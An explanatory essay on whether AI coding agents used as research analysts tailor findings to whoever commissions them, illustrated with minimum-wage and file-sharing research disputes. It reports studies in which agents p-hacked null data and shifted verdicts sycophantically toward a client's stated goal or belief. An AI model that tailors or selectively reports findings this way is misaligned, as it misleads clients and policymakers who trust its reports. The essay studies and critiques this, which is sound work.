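# Do AI research assistants tailor their findings to whoever commissions them?

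## What it means to tailor a finding to a client

Trade associations, unions, companies and public agencies have long paid researchers to study questions in which they have a stake. Software can now do much of that work. An AI analyst is a language model that receives data and a question, writes and runs its own code, and reports a conclusion. Its client is the person or body that commissions the analysis and may gain from a particular answer. Tailoring is a change in the reported finding caused by who the client is or what the client wants, while the data and the question stay the same. These tools are already widely used. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an early 2026 survey in which 20 percent of quantitative social scientists, and 39 percent of economists, regularly used coding agents.

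Suppose a state has raised its minimum wage. A restaurant association sends an AI analyst the state's payroll records for the years around the rise and asks whether it reduced employment among low-paid workers. The next day a union sends the same files with the same question, changing only the line that names the client. If the analyst tells the association that the rise reduced employment and tells the union that it did not, something has probably gone wrong, though it is not obvious what.

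### From prompt to report

Gunsilius and colleagues use a minimum-wage question to describe how such an analysis runs. The researcher puts the data files in a folder, starts the agent, states the question and sketches a design in as much or as little detail as they like. The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them based on the results, and chooses an estimate to report. It also fills any gaps in the instructions. The political scientist Pepinsky, in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, will guess at a regression model if nobody specifies one, and will usually guess correctly. He says he could have a draft article in ten minutes if he gave it a dataset and a codebook.

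An agent has many choices to make even when the commission is fairly strict. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each AI analyst a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The analyst still chose how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which other variables to control for and which estimator to use. It then had to deliver its code, a written report and a verdict on whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. The verdict is distinct from the estimates behind it, because either can change without the other.

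Gunsilius and colleagues write the whole process as *Q* = *A*<sub>r</sub>(*D*, *Ξ*). The analysis the agent reports, *Q*, depends on the prompt *r*, the data *D*, and a random element *Ξ*, included because a language model rarely does exactly the same thing twice.

### Why the payroll records leave the answer open

States don't assign minimum wage rises at random, and nobody can observe the same restaurants in the same months without the rise, so the analyst has to build a comparison, perhaps from a neighbouring state or from workers who already earned more than the new minimum. Several comparisons are defensible, and they can give different answers. When different parties also gain from different answers, the question is fully contested. Many economic questions are not contested in this way. The materials for *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) give the minimum wage's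 effect on employment as an example where ideological camps expect different signs, and the effect of an oil price shock on inflation as one where they expect the same sign.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and "employment among low-paid workers" is too vague to be one. It could refer to teenagers or adults, and to hours worked or the number of people employed. The same change can also be expressed in different ways. If a worker's yearly chance of losing a job goes from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, the risk difference is one percentage point and the odds ratio is about two. Both figures are correct, but a client who wants the effect to look small would probably prefer the first, and one who wants it to look large would probably prefer the second. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance so that two analysts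 could not seem to disagree merely because they had estimated different quantities.

A specification is a complete set of analytical choices, covering the outcome, sample, controls, model and method of inference. For example, "log headcount, restaurants only, compared with the neighbouring state, with standard errors clustered by county" is most of a specification. Analytical freedom is the range of defensible specifications open to the analyst, and it can be very large. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) set 150 AI agents to test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data, without a client. On the trend in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percent a year. Whether the agent measured volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95 percent of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was a quarter of a percent or less.

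Dollars and shares are different quantities, so a more careful question would sometimes have removed the problem. But in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposed beliefs and saw similar gaps between their findings even after fixing the target quantity for all of them.

The analyst also can't avoid the choice by running every specification. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica describes asking Claude Code to vary the main decisions in one of her own papers. It did so quickly, then summed up by counting how often the result was significant. She objects that specifications are not random draws from anything, so the count has no clear meaning. In a commissioned study, whoever draws up the list of specifications could also pad it with near-copies of a favourable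 model.

P-hacking is the use of analytical freedom to reach statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant. An analyst who tests restaurants, then fast food, then fast food in small towns, and continues until they have run twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, has a 64 percent chance of at least one "significant" result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a case in which investigators found that researchers had sliced, reanalysed and selectively reported their data until effects appeared. AI agents do something similar with little encouragement. Gunsilius and colleagues asked four agents for a compelling finding in simulated data where every true effect was zero, without telling them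 which finding to prefer. The agents returned significant results between 54 and 98 percent of the time.

A tailored finding shifts in the direction of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model might abandon a correct date because the user insists on a wrong one. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94 percent thought sycophancy was a significant problem, though they disagreed considerably about which behaviours qualify. Of the papers, 44 dealt with models openly giving in on a checkable fact. Only 16 dealt with the subtler kind, in which hedging, framing, selective evidence or omission favours the user's leaning on a matter of opinion or interpretation. A tailored payroll study would mostly look like the subtler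 kind. Ye and colleagues also treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs, without assuming any motive, and the same applies to tailoring.

### The gap between clients, in numbers

A researcher can measure tailoring by giving the same model the same data and question many times for each of two clients, then subtracting one client's average estimate from the other's. In the notation above, the prompt *r* consists of a question and a client, and only the client varies. Averaging over many runs reduces the variation due to *Ξ*.

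Here are ten invented runs on the payroll question. Each figure is the estimated percentage change in employment.

| Client | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant association | −4.0 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Union | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The gap between clients is 2.0 points. That is the tailoring.

Runs for the same client also vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points within each row, and they would vary even if the analyst had never heard of either client. Comparing one run for the association with one for the union could have shown a difference of anything from zero to 4 points. With five runs for each client, the standard error of the gap is 0.5, so a gap of 2.0 is hard to attribute to chance.

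Now suppose the records are simulated, with a true effect of −0.5. The midpoint of the two averages is −2.0, so the analyst overstates the job losses by 1.5 points, apart from any difference between clients. Comparing clients can't reveal this error because it is in both clients' averages. An analyst that reported −2.0 to everyone would be even-handed and still wrong. The union's average is closer to the truth, but that isn't evidence that its report was the untailored one. A third set of runs with no client named would help to show which of the two clients had influenced the analyst's findings.

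Nobody knows the true effect in real payroll records, so only the gap and the scatter can be measured. One advantage of simulated data, which Allen and Peterson (2026) used for an experiment on hospital mergers in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, is that the true effect is known. Their notion of integrity, that conclusions should depend only on the data, the estimand and the identifying assumptions, comes close to the absence of tailoring. They compare the alternative to a calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 because the user has said "I really need this to equal 5". A robustness check, which varies defensible choices to see whether a result survives, does not test for tailoring, because a finding can survive every such check and still shift when the client changes.

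The same subtraction works for verdicts, using the share of runs that support the claim instead of the average estimate. It measures the analyst's behaviour over many runs, so it cannot show that a single report was tailored, and each report may look fine on its own. Miao and colleagues sent the reports of agents with opposed beliefs to reviewers who saw the specification but not the belief behind it. An AI reviewer passed 86 percent of the reports, and in a sample of 40, a majority of human experts passed 78 percent.

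### Advocacy, other questions and the analyst's own beliefs

A client may legitimately want an advocate, who starts from a conclusion and gathers support for it, rather than an analyst, who reports where the evidence points. The union is free to ask for the strongest honest case that the rise caused no job losses, provided the result is presented as a brief so that readers can discount it accordingly. Those readers have to be told, because a legislator who receives the result as a study won't know that the union ordered a one-sided search.

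"I want to show that the rise cost jobs" is harder to classify, because a model trained to be helpful might reasonably take it as a request for a brief. Allen and Peterson answer that a helpful analyst can present results charitably, add caveats or suggest further analyses without changing the conclusions, but that if the estimate or its significance changes, something other than evidence is influencing the result. That seems right for anything presented as a finding. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that even a researcher acting in good faith can set off an outcome-driven search just by describing a task in terms of the expected result.

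Clients also have different needs. The association may care about headcount in restaurants, and the union about what low-paid workers take home. If hours fall by 2 percent while hourly pay rises by 8 percent, weekly earnings rise by nearly 6 percent, so an analyst can correctly report a loss to the association and a gain to the union. This is legitimate when the client chose the question and the report states it, but it becomes tailoring when both clients asked the same question and the analyst switched to a more favorable measure for one of them without saying so.

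The analyst's own prior belief is a separate source of bias. A model whose training biased it toward the view that minimum wages destroy jobs would overstate job losses whether it reported to the association or the union, so the bias would be part of the shared error. The experiments do not always separate this kind of bias from tailoring. Miao and colleagues assigned the analyst a belief and mentioned no client, so strictly they measured the effect of an instructed prior. Their result still bears on tailoring, since a client who writes the prompt can include a belief in it. A belief cue is wording that tells the analyst what to believe or what the client believes, whereas a goal cue tells it which result the client wants.

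### Where tailoring can enter

A commissioned study offers a good many openings:

- The question: "low-paid workers" becomes teenagers for one client and all hourly staff for the other.
- The data: the analyst drops a restaurant chain with odd-looking payrolls from one analysis and keeps it in the other.
- The specification: the comparison group is the neighbouring state, or it is better-paid workers in the same state.
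- Stopping: a first estimate shows job losses. For the association the analyst stops there, and for the union it goes looking for a confounder.
- The choice of result: the analyst has fitted forty models and has to put one in the headline.
- The verdict: an estimate of −1 percent, with a confidence interval that includes zero, turns into "no evidence of job losses" or into "consistent with job losses".
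- The wording: the same loss is "modest" or "up to 4 percent", and the caveat comes in the first paragraph or the last.
- Publication: the client prints the report or leaves it in a drawer.

Miao and colleagues could observe several of these because they logged every model their agents fitted. The gap between the results of agents with opposed beliefs was near zero in the first of ten rounds, grew as the agents explored, and widened again when each agent picked the result to report. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found the problem at a later stage, in the agents' verdicts. An instruction to select supporting results raised support in one agent's verdicts on an immigration question from 10 to 90 percent, while its estimates hardly changed. Pepinsky had much the same impression from ordinary use, where he found the code good but thought the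 agent seemed to be guessing what he wanted to hear when it interpreted results.

The 2026 experiments broadly show that goal cues shift what many AI analysts report, sometimes drastically. The effects of belief cues alone range from nothing detectable to opposite conclusions. The size of the shift depends heavily on the model and the task, and some models' reports barely change.

Choosing which results to publish is the only way of tailoring a finding that the analyst can't control, and cheap analysis makes it easier. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, a run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a client could order fifty for about $84 and publish the one it liked best. From the ten runs above, the association would publish −4.0 and the union 0.0. This would work even if the AI analyst treated both clients exactly alike, because results vary between runs.

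## Minimum wages: New Jersey, Seattle and California

The invented payroll question resembles real ones that economists have argued over for more than thirty years. On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 an hour to $5.05, while neighboring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. For *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania, mostly by telephone, shortly before the rise and again seven to eight months later. Textbook theory predicted that New Jersey's restaurants would cut staff.

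### New Jersey: four averages and a subtraction

The main result needs only four numbers. Each is the average number of full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant, with a part-timer counting as half.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |
| New Jersey minus Pennsylvania | | | +2.75 |

Card and Krueger, using unrounded averages, report 2.76, or about 13 percent of a restaurant's staff. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Subtracting "before" from "after" removes fixed differences between the states, such as Pennsylvania's larger restaurants. Subtracting Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's removes the effects of anything that affected both states alike, such as the season or the recession. The remainder is the effect of the minimum wage, provided that staffing in New Jersey's restaurants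 would otherwise have changed by the same amount as in Pennsylvania's.

The estimate depends heavily on that proviso. Most of the 2.75 comes from losses in Pennsylvania, and if Pennsylvania had held steady, the same New Jersey figures would have given an effect of 0.59. Card and Krueger checked the proviso by looking at New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5 or more, which the law barely affected. Those restaurants lost an average of 2.16 workers each, compared with 2.28 for Pennsylvania restaurants with figures in both rounds, which is decent support for the comparison. The estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (its standard error is 1.36), and Card and Krueger cautiously concluded that they had found no indication that the rise reduced employment.

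### The restaurant lobby's payroll records

The counterattack came from Richard Berman, whom The American Prospect (2001) describes as a lobbyist for restaurant companies and executive director of the Employment Policies Institute. Manufacturers, restaurants and retailers funded the institute, according to *The Minimum Wage and Job Loss* (Schmitt, 1996). The institute gathered payroll records from 71 restaurants and gave them to the economists David Neumark and William Wascher. In March 1995 Berman wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the records showed job losses and that the telephone data were "worse than flawed".

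Neumark and Wascher saw the conflict of interest. As Schmitt recounts, they spoke to every franchise owner who had supplied data, obtained signed statements, and contacted the franchisees in a trade directory to check that the institute had not held back inconvenient restaurants. They then took over the data collection and added their own records. Their paper, *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, estimated from 230 restaurants that the increase had cut employment by 4.6 percent relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger's data for comparable restaurants implied a gain of 17.6 percent. Since the minimum wage rose by 18.8 percent, the 4.6 percent payroll estimate gives an elasticity of −0.24, meaning that each 1 percent increase in the minimum wage reduced employment by about a quarter of a percent.

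They also had a valid complaint about the survey, which asked managers how many full-time and part-time workers the restaurant employed. A manager could have answered for the shift, the day or the pay period. Changes in employment varied three times as much in the survey as in the payroll records. Card and Krueger replied that noise in the outcome does not bias the comparison as long as managers in both states misreport in the same way. That is correct, but noise still makes a single estimate less reliable.

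Card and Krueger's reply (2000), which has the same title as their original article, used a third source, the employment counts that firms file for unemployment-insurance tax and the Bureau of Labor Statistics holds. These records covered the sampled chains and did not depend on responses to a phone survey. In the original counties, New Jersey gained about half a worker per reporting unit relative to Pennsylvania, with a standard error of about one. The 1994 survey had shown a surprising gain of 2.4 on the same headcount basis, so most of the increase disappeared in the official data, though it did not become a loss.

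They also analyzed parts of the payroll sample separately. All 23 Pennsylvania restaurants in the institute's original batch belonged to a single Burger King franchisee. Those restaurants had been expanding fast, which made New Jersey look bad by comparison. The estimated effect was −1.28 full-time workers per restaurant in the institute's batch and −0.05 in the records that Neumark and Wascher collected themselves. It was −0.85 in the pooled sample and +0.37 when that franchisee's restaurants were excluded.

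None of this shows that Berman picked the franchisee for its growth. A lobbyist who called people he knew could have ended up with the same sample. Card and Krueger also point out that Neumark and Wascher's letter to franchisees mentioned working with a restaurant-supported lobbying organisation, which could have influenced who replied. The precautions dealt with forged or withheld records but couldn't make the sample representative.

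On the other side of the debate, Schmitt was writing for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports minimum wage increases (and shares its initials with Berman's). He took two estimates from a 1995 draft by Neumark and Wascher, −0.95 workers in the lobby's sample and −0.50 in Neumark and Wascher's own, the second with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.41 to +0.41. His subtitle, "Opponents of wage hike find no effect", goes further than this interval supports. The interval includes losses larger than the estimate from the lobby's sample, so the most he could conclude from it was that there was no clear evidence of a loss.

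Both sides gave some ground. Card and Krueger now concluded that the rise "probably had no effect" on total fast-food employment, and possibly had a small positive one. They accepted that some samples and specifications show slightly weaker growth in New Jersey, and they did not rule out a small cut in hours per worker. Neumark and Wascher restated their final position in a later review of minimum wage research. They still thought the payroll records were a reasonable basis for concluding that employment fell, but with the official data added they were more confident of a weaker claim, that the rise did not increase employment. Neither side ended up defending a large effect, and their final positions are much closer than the estimates of +17.6 and −4.6 percent.

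Neumark and Wascher add that even a perfect fast-food study would not settle how a higher minimum wage affects low-wage employment as a whole. If sandwich shops and small independents rely more on low-wage labour than the big chains do, a higher minimum raises their prices more and can send customers to the chains. Fast-food employment might then rise while total low-wage employment falls.

### Seattle: one city and two estimands

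Seattle raised its minimum wage from $9.47 to as much as $11 in 2015 and $13 in 2016. A University of Washington team's *Seattle Minimum Wage Final Report* estimated that the first step lowered low-wage workers' employment rate by about one percentage point. The team's later paper, *Minimum Wage Increases, Wages, and Low-Wage Employment* (Jardim, Long and colleagues, 2017), estimated a far larger loss from the second step. It found that hours worked in jobs paying under $19 an hour fell by 9.4 percent, while hourly pay in those jobs rose by 3.1 percent. Together, these changes imply that low-wage workers' total earnings fell by about 6.6 percent (0.906 × 1.031 ≈ 0.934).

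Days earlier, Michael Reich and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had reported that pay in Seattle's food services had risen with no detectable job losses.

The two teams measured different things. The Washington team used state records that include hours, and it covered low-paid jobs in every industry. It left out most businesses with several sites because the records did not show which branch a person worked at. The Berkeley team used official counts of jobs and payroll, which do not include hours, and covered food service jobs at all wage levels, including those at chains. Both teams used the synthetic control method, which compares the city with a weighted mix of other areas chosen to best match its path before the policy. The Washington team drew those areas from elsewhere in the state, while the Berkeley team drew them from across the country.

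The choice of outcome is probably the most important of these differences. When Jardim and colleagues looked at restaurant employment at all wage levels in their own data, they also found an effect of about zero, so the same team could have reported either result from the same records.

A fixed wage threshold can make raises look like job losses. In a booming city, employers raise pay for ordinary reasons, and a job that goes from $18.50 to $19.50 drops out of the count. In *Minimum-Wage Increases and Low-Wage Employment*, Jardim, Long and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that such jobs account for part of the measured fall, so the aggregate analysis probably overstates the loss. A revised abstract of the earlier working paper had already lowered the fall in hours to 6 to 7 percent. The elasticities in the 2022 article run from −0.2 to −2.0, and a reader could take −0.2 as ordinary and −2.0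 as a disaster.

The team also changed the question between the two papers. In *Minimum Wage Increases and Individual Employment Trajectories*, Jardim, Long and colleagues (2018) followed people who already held low-wage jobs before the minimum wage rose. Those workers lost some hours but earned slightly more per week. A union could accurately quote the 2018 paper and a restaurant association the 2017 one, even though both papers came from the same researchers.

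Researchers also disagreed about how large Seattle's increase was. Econofact's *What Does the Seattle Experience Teach Us About Minimum Wages?* suggested that the new minimum wages, which were higher after inflation than those in most earlier research, might do more damage. The Economic Policy Institute responded that minimum wages should be compared with the local median wage, and that by this measure Seattle's $13 was within the range of past increases.

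The city government was a client here. It helped fund the Washington study, alongside several foundations, and the team states in the 2022 article that it neither sought nor received money from labour or business organisations. Seattle Weekly reported in June 2017 that the mayor's office had seen a draft of the Washington paper and passed it to the Berkeley group for comment, and that the favourable Berkeley report then came out about a week before the unfavourable Washington one. Asking outside economists to check a draft is normal, but it is less comfortable when the client sends an unwelcome draft to economists with a record of finding the opposite, and their own report comes out first. Even so, the Washington team published an unfavourable result despite the city's funding.

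### California's 20-dollar fast-food wage

On April 1, 2024, California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 for workers at fast-food chains with more than 60 locations nationwide. The dispute has continued since then and involves some of the same people.

Reich, with Denis Sosinskiy of the University of California, Davis, reported within months that pay had risen by 18 percent without reducing employment, and that a $4 hamburger cost about 15 cents more, according to KQED. Reich's April 2026 paper estimated that weekly wages had risen by 11 percent and prices by about 1.5 percent, again with no fall in employment, according to Fortune (2026). Berkeley published both. The Governor of California's *What Fox News won't report* (2026) then presented the research under the words "ZERO job loss". No study of this kind can establish exactly zero job loss, because every estimate has a margin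 of error.

By contrast, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that employment fell in two official datasets. Its median estimates after one year are declines of 3 percent in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages and 1.5 percent in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. After two years, the decline is about 3.5 percent in both. *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment*, a brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, brought the finding of a decline to a wider audience.

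Whether a study finds job losses does not depend only on whether it uses official or private data. In *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube (2026) used the same two official sources and reached a milder conclusion. He ran 32 specifications and expressed each result as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1 percent that wages actually rose. The elasticities ranged from −0.29 to +0.26.

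The two papers are closer than their summaries suggest. The Cato brief estimates that fast-food wages rose about 8 percent relative to the rest of the country. With that wage increase, Dube's range of elasticities implies anything from a 2.3 percent fall in employment to a 2.1 percent rise. The rival one-year estimate of −1.5 percent is inside that range, and the estimate of −3 percent is a little outside it. But if an analyst divides the same 3 percent fall by Berkeley's 11 percent wage gain, the elasticity is −0.27, which is within Dube's range. This comparison is rough because the two wage figures cover different workers, but the 11 percent figure would be useful to a client who wanted the job loss to look ordinary.

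Several other choices separate the California estimates:

- Coverage: the working paper measures limited-service restaurants as an industry, which includes small chains and independents that the law exempts. If workers or customers moved to those, an industry total would hide some of the loss at the big chains.
- Source: Reich's 2026 paper combined Glassdoor and Square pay data with counts of workers entering restaurants, which the firm Advan derives from mobile phone locations. This is independent of the official series but measures employment less directly.
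- Time: the fall in the Workforce Indicators more than doubles between the first year and the second, so a client who prefers a small loss would do well to commission early.
- Turnover: Dube found that far fewer workers left their jobs after the rise, and thinks this helps to explain why one official series looks somewhat worse than the other.

The two sides also disagreed about prices. Reich's 2026 paper tracked menus on the delivery service DoorDash. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* compared official price indices for all food away from home in four California metropolitan areas with those in 17 elsewhere, and found a rise of 3.3 to 3.6 percent. This is more than twice Reich's figure, even though the category includes many restaurants the law doesn't cover. The paper attributes this partly to the effect spilling over to other restaurants.

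The Washington Times (2026) reported on a study that reached a much stronger conclusion with a much weaker design. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, interviewed owners and managers at more than 100 restaurants, reviewed their records, and described "a plethora of negative outcomes". Owners know their businesses, but they also have a stake in the answer, and interviews in one region cannot show what would have happened without the law.

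### Rival summaries of the whole literature

Researchers who review the whole literature also disagree, often along the same lines as the original studies. Neumark, Salas and Wascher concluded in 2012 that minimum wages still raise pay for some workers but eliminate jobs for others. Berman's institute supported Neumark and Salas's work on that paper, and the authors state that they kept full editorial control. Allegretto, Dube and colleagues, including Reich, replied in *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies* (2016) that well-designed comparisons show only small effects on teenage employment. Their own institutions paid for the work.

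They disagreed mainly about the comparison group. One tradition, which Neumark and Wascher helped to start, compares all states over many years, after adjusting for permanent differences between states and for national economic changes. The other, which Dube, Reich and colleagues trace to the New Jersey study, compares places close to each other, because neighbours are more likely to share the same economic shocks. Neumark and his co-authors object that this only replaces the untested assumption that all states are comparable with another, that neighbours are more comparable.

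Neumark and Wascher's longer review discounts some evidence that favours their side, so the reviews are not plain advocacy. It discusses a set of studies that found large job losses for teenagers, with elasticities of about −0.3, because they did not account for national changes from year to year. Neumark and Wascher mark those results as less convincing.

Reviewers can also summarise the same estimates differently. *Myth or Measurement* collects the main estimates from published American studies, in most cases by asking the researchers which they preferred, and finds that a clear majority are negative. Dube reports a median own-wage elasticity of −0.02 across 27 state increases since 2010. Both can be right if most estimates lie slightly below zero. Counting the negative estimates then makes the harm look well established, while taking the median makes it look negligible. A client who commissions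 a literature review can therefore gain from the choice of summary.

The influence of funding is hard to separate from the economists' own convictions in these disputes. Neumark, Reich and Dube have each reached broadly consistent answers over many years and under various funders, so an interested party can approach the economist whose past results it likes. Determining whether sponsors change findings in general requires the wider evidence on sponsored research.

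### The same data in an AI analyst's hands

An AI analyst given the New Jersey data would face these decisions within minutes, and would usually see the estimate before settling on any of them. The table gives pairs of results that Card and Krueger calculated from the same data. The first two rows show New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania, in workers per restaurant.

| Decision | One version | Another version |
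|---|---|---|
| Outcome, in 52 restaurants with both measures | Payroll hours ÷ 35: −0.43 | Staff other than managers: +1.39 |
| Controls, in all 235 payroll restaurants | None: −0.85 | Chain, ownership and length of pay period: −0.09 |
| Weighting, in the 1994 survey | Each restaurant counts equally: +5% | Larger restaurants count for more: +13% |
| Unemployment control, in statewide restaurant data | Annual average: −0.11% per 1% on the minimum wage | Rate for the months studied: −0.03% |

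Most of these estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they are useful to a client because none is strong enough to discredit the others. An analyst could defend every cell in the first row, since hours matter to an employer's wage bill and headcount matters to someone looking for a job. In the last row, however, matching the unemployment rate to the months studied is better practice. An analyst could easily miss this if it stopped at the first regression that suited its client.

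The pay-period control shows how obscure such a choice can be. Owners reported hours weekly, every two weeks or monthly, and hours grew faster among those who reported every two weeks. Card and Krueger suspected that Thanksgiving closures and a December storm fell into some pay periods and not others, but they could not confirm it because nobody had recorded the dates. An AI analyst that added the control for one client and omitted it for the other could change the finding from a loss to almost no change, and few readers would notice.

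The lobby's institute made the most consequential choice in New Jersey before any of these, when it decided which restaurants to approach. An AI analyst given a client's files inherits that choice. It could run every specification in the table without learning that one franchisee owned all the Pennsylvania restaurants in the first batch, unless the files included an owner's name and it checked. Card and Krueger found the problem by consulting official records that neither side had collected.

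## Copyright: file sharing, a delayed European study and AI training

Card and Krueger could check the restaurant lobby's sample against official employment records. In the best-known dispute over music piracy, outsiders have been unable to do a similar check because the researchers who held the download records still had not released them ten years after publication.

Napster, the first popular service for swapping music files, started in 1999. CD shipments in the United States fell by 25 percent between 2000 and 2005. Record companies blamed file sharing and sued thousands of people for it. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, found that the effect of downloads on sales was "statistically indistinguishable from zero".

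### German school holidays and American record sales

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf used logs from two servers on OpenNap, a small file-sharing network. The logs covered 1.75 million downloads over the last 17 weeks of 2002, about 0.01 percent of the world's total. The researchers matched 47,709 downloads by American users to songs on 680 albums and compared these downloads with each album's weekly sales.

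Directly comparing downloads with sales makes piracy look good for sales, because people both buy and download popular albums. One way around this problem is to use an instrument, a variable that shifts the supposed cause, here downloading, and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf used the number of German schoolchildren on holiday each week. American users got about one in six of their files from Germany. During the holidays, the argument goes, German teenagers spent more time online and stayed up late enough to overlap with the American evening, which made songs easier to find and quicker to download. The German school holidays gave Americans no other reason to buy more or fewer records.

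In the first stage of the calculation, each extra million pupils on holiday raised an album's weekly downloads in the sample by 0.67, compared with an average of 4.4. The second stage relates sales only to the part of downloading that the holidays predict. With the holidays as the only instrument, one more download in the sample raised an album's sales by an estimated 3 copies, with a standard error of 194. Scaled up to the whole industry, the paper's most negative estimate implies that file sharing reduced sales by 6.5 million albums in 2002, and its most positive implies that it increased them by 8.9 million. The industry sold 803 million CDs that year.

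These estimates are all small, but some are very imprecise. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf state that even their least precise results rule out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, which is less than a third of the fall in 2002. The single-instrument version can't support that limit on its own. Scaled up in the same way, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 91 million albums to a gain of about 92 million, which includes the entire fall. The narrower intervals come from versions that let the effect of the holidays vary by album.

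The main analysis is also narrow. It measures whether an album sells fewer copies around the weeks when it becomes easier to download, whereas the industry wanted to know how file sharing had affected total sales over several years. To address that broader question, the paper adds four "quasi-experiments" that use longer-term data.

### Liebowitz's objections and the authors' reply

Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, made his case in *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* (2016). Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf answered in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* (2016), and Liebowitz replied in *Responding to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's Attempted Defense of Their Piracy Paper* (2017).

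One objection concerns the holiday figures. The 2007 article reports that an average of 9.855 million of Germany's 12.491 million pupils were on holiday in any given week. That is 79 percent, during a period that was mostly term time. Liebowitz checked the school calendar and concluded that the figure was about four times too high. He says the authors' reply did not address this. The error may be harmless, since multiplying an instrument by four throughout leaves the second-stage estimate unchanged. But it could distort the result if its size varied from week to week, and nobody can check that without the data.

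Liebowitz also found that the article's chart of holidays is a week behind the download logs. The chart shows the autumn break in Rhineland-Palatinate in weeks five and six, although by the calendar it fell in weeks four and five. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf give the correct weeks in their text, so the mistake may be confined to the chart.

A more serious problem is the size of the first-stage estimate. It implies that if the reported average number of pupils on holiday went back to school, downloads would fall by about 6.6 per album from an average of 4.4, which is impossible. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf reply that most albums had no downloads in a typical week and that a few popular ones drive the result. Going from no pupils on holiday to all of them adds 8.3 downloads, less than the average among albums that had any. This makes the arithmetic possible, but German schoolchildren would still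 need to have had an enormous influence on American downloading.

Liebowitz estimated that a typical German holiday affected only 0.14 percent of the files available to Americans. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf objected that he had left out many older pupils and young children, and that schoolchildren probably made up about half of file sharers. Liebowitz answered that their estimate of one-half would raise his figure only to about 0.47 percent.

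The authors compared their download data with file-sharing traffic on Internet2, a network that mainly links American universities, to show that the data were realistic. They reported a correlation of +0.49, but Liebowitz got −0.68. The 17 pairs of weekly figures he printed give about −0.65, so at least his sign is right for the raw totals. The authors had first adjusted for the number of albums on sale, but it is hard to know whether that explains the difference without seeing their calculations. Liebowitz himself thinks a university network is a poor guide to piracy in general.

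The holidays seem to be a poor basis for the main result. An estimate from a bad instrument isn't evidence for or against an effect, so this problem doesn't show that file sharing caused the fall in sales.

The quasi-experiments used public data, so Liebowitz (2017) could rerun all four in *A replication of four quasi-experiments and three facts*. He reports that none held up. In one, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf had related monthly record sales to the number of file sharers and found a small, insignificant negative effect. When Liebowitz added the unemployment rate as a control, the effect quadrupled and became significant. He argued that unemployed people have less money for albums and more time to pirate them. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf countered that unemployment and file sharing had a correlation of −0.87 in those months, too strong for a regression to separate their effects. Both arguments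 are reasonable, so an AI analyst working for a record company or a file-sharing service could defend whichever specification its client preferred.

### Who held the data, and who had a stake

According to Liebowitz (2017), in a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, the authors publicly promised to release their download data, then told reporters four years later that they had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The Journal of Political Economy, which published the paper, requires authors to disclose their data, but Lott relays an account in *The Problematic "famous file-sharing paper"* that the rule did not cover this article because of when the journal accepted it.

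The journal rejected a comment from Liebowitz. *Controversy Over JPE Paper on File Sharing* (Klein, 2008) relays a German newspaper's report that the editor had asked Strumpf for a reply to the comment and then used that reply as an anonymous referee's report. Another journal published Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's 2016 defence but turned down Liebowitz's rejoinder. Liebowitz points out that this journal's editor had co-written work with Oberholzer-Gee. These accounts come largely from Liebowitz's side, but the missing data are a problem whoever is right about the journals.

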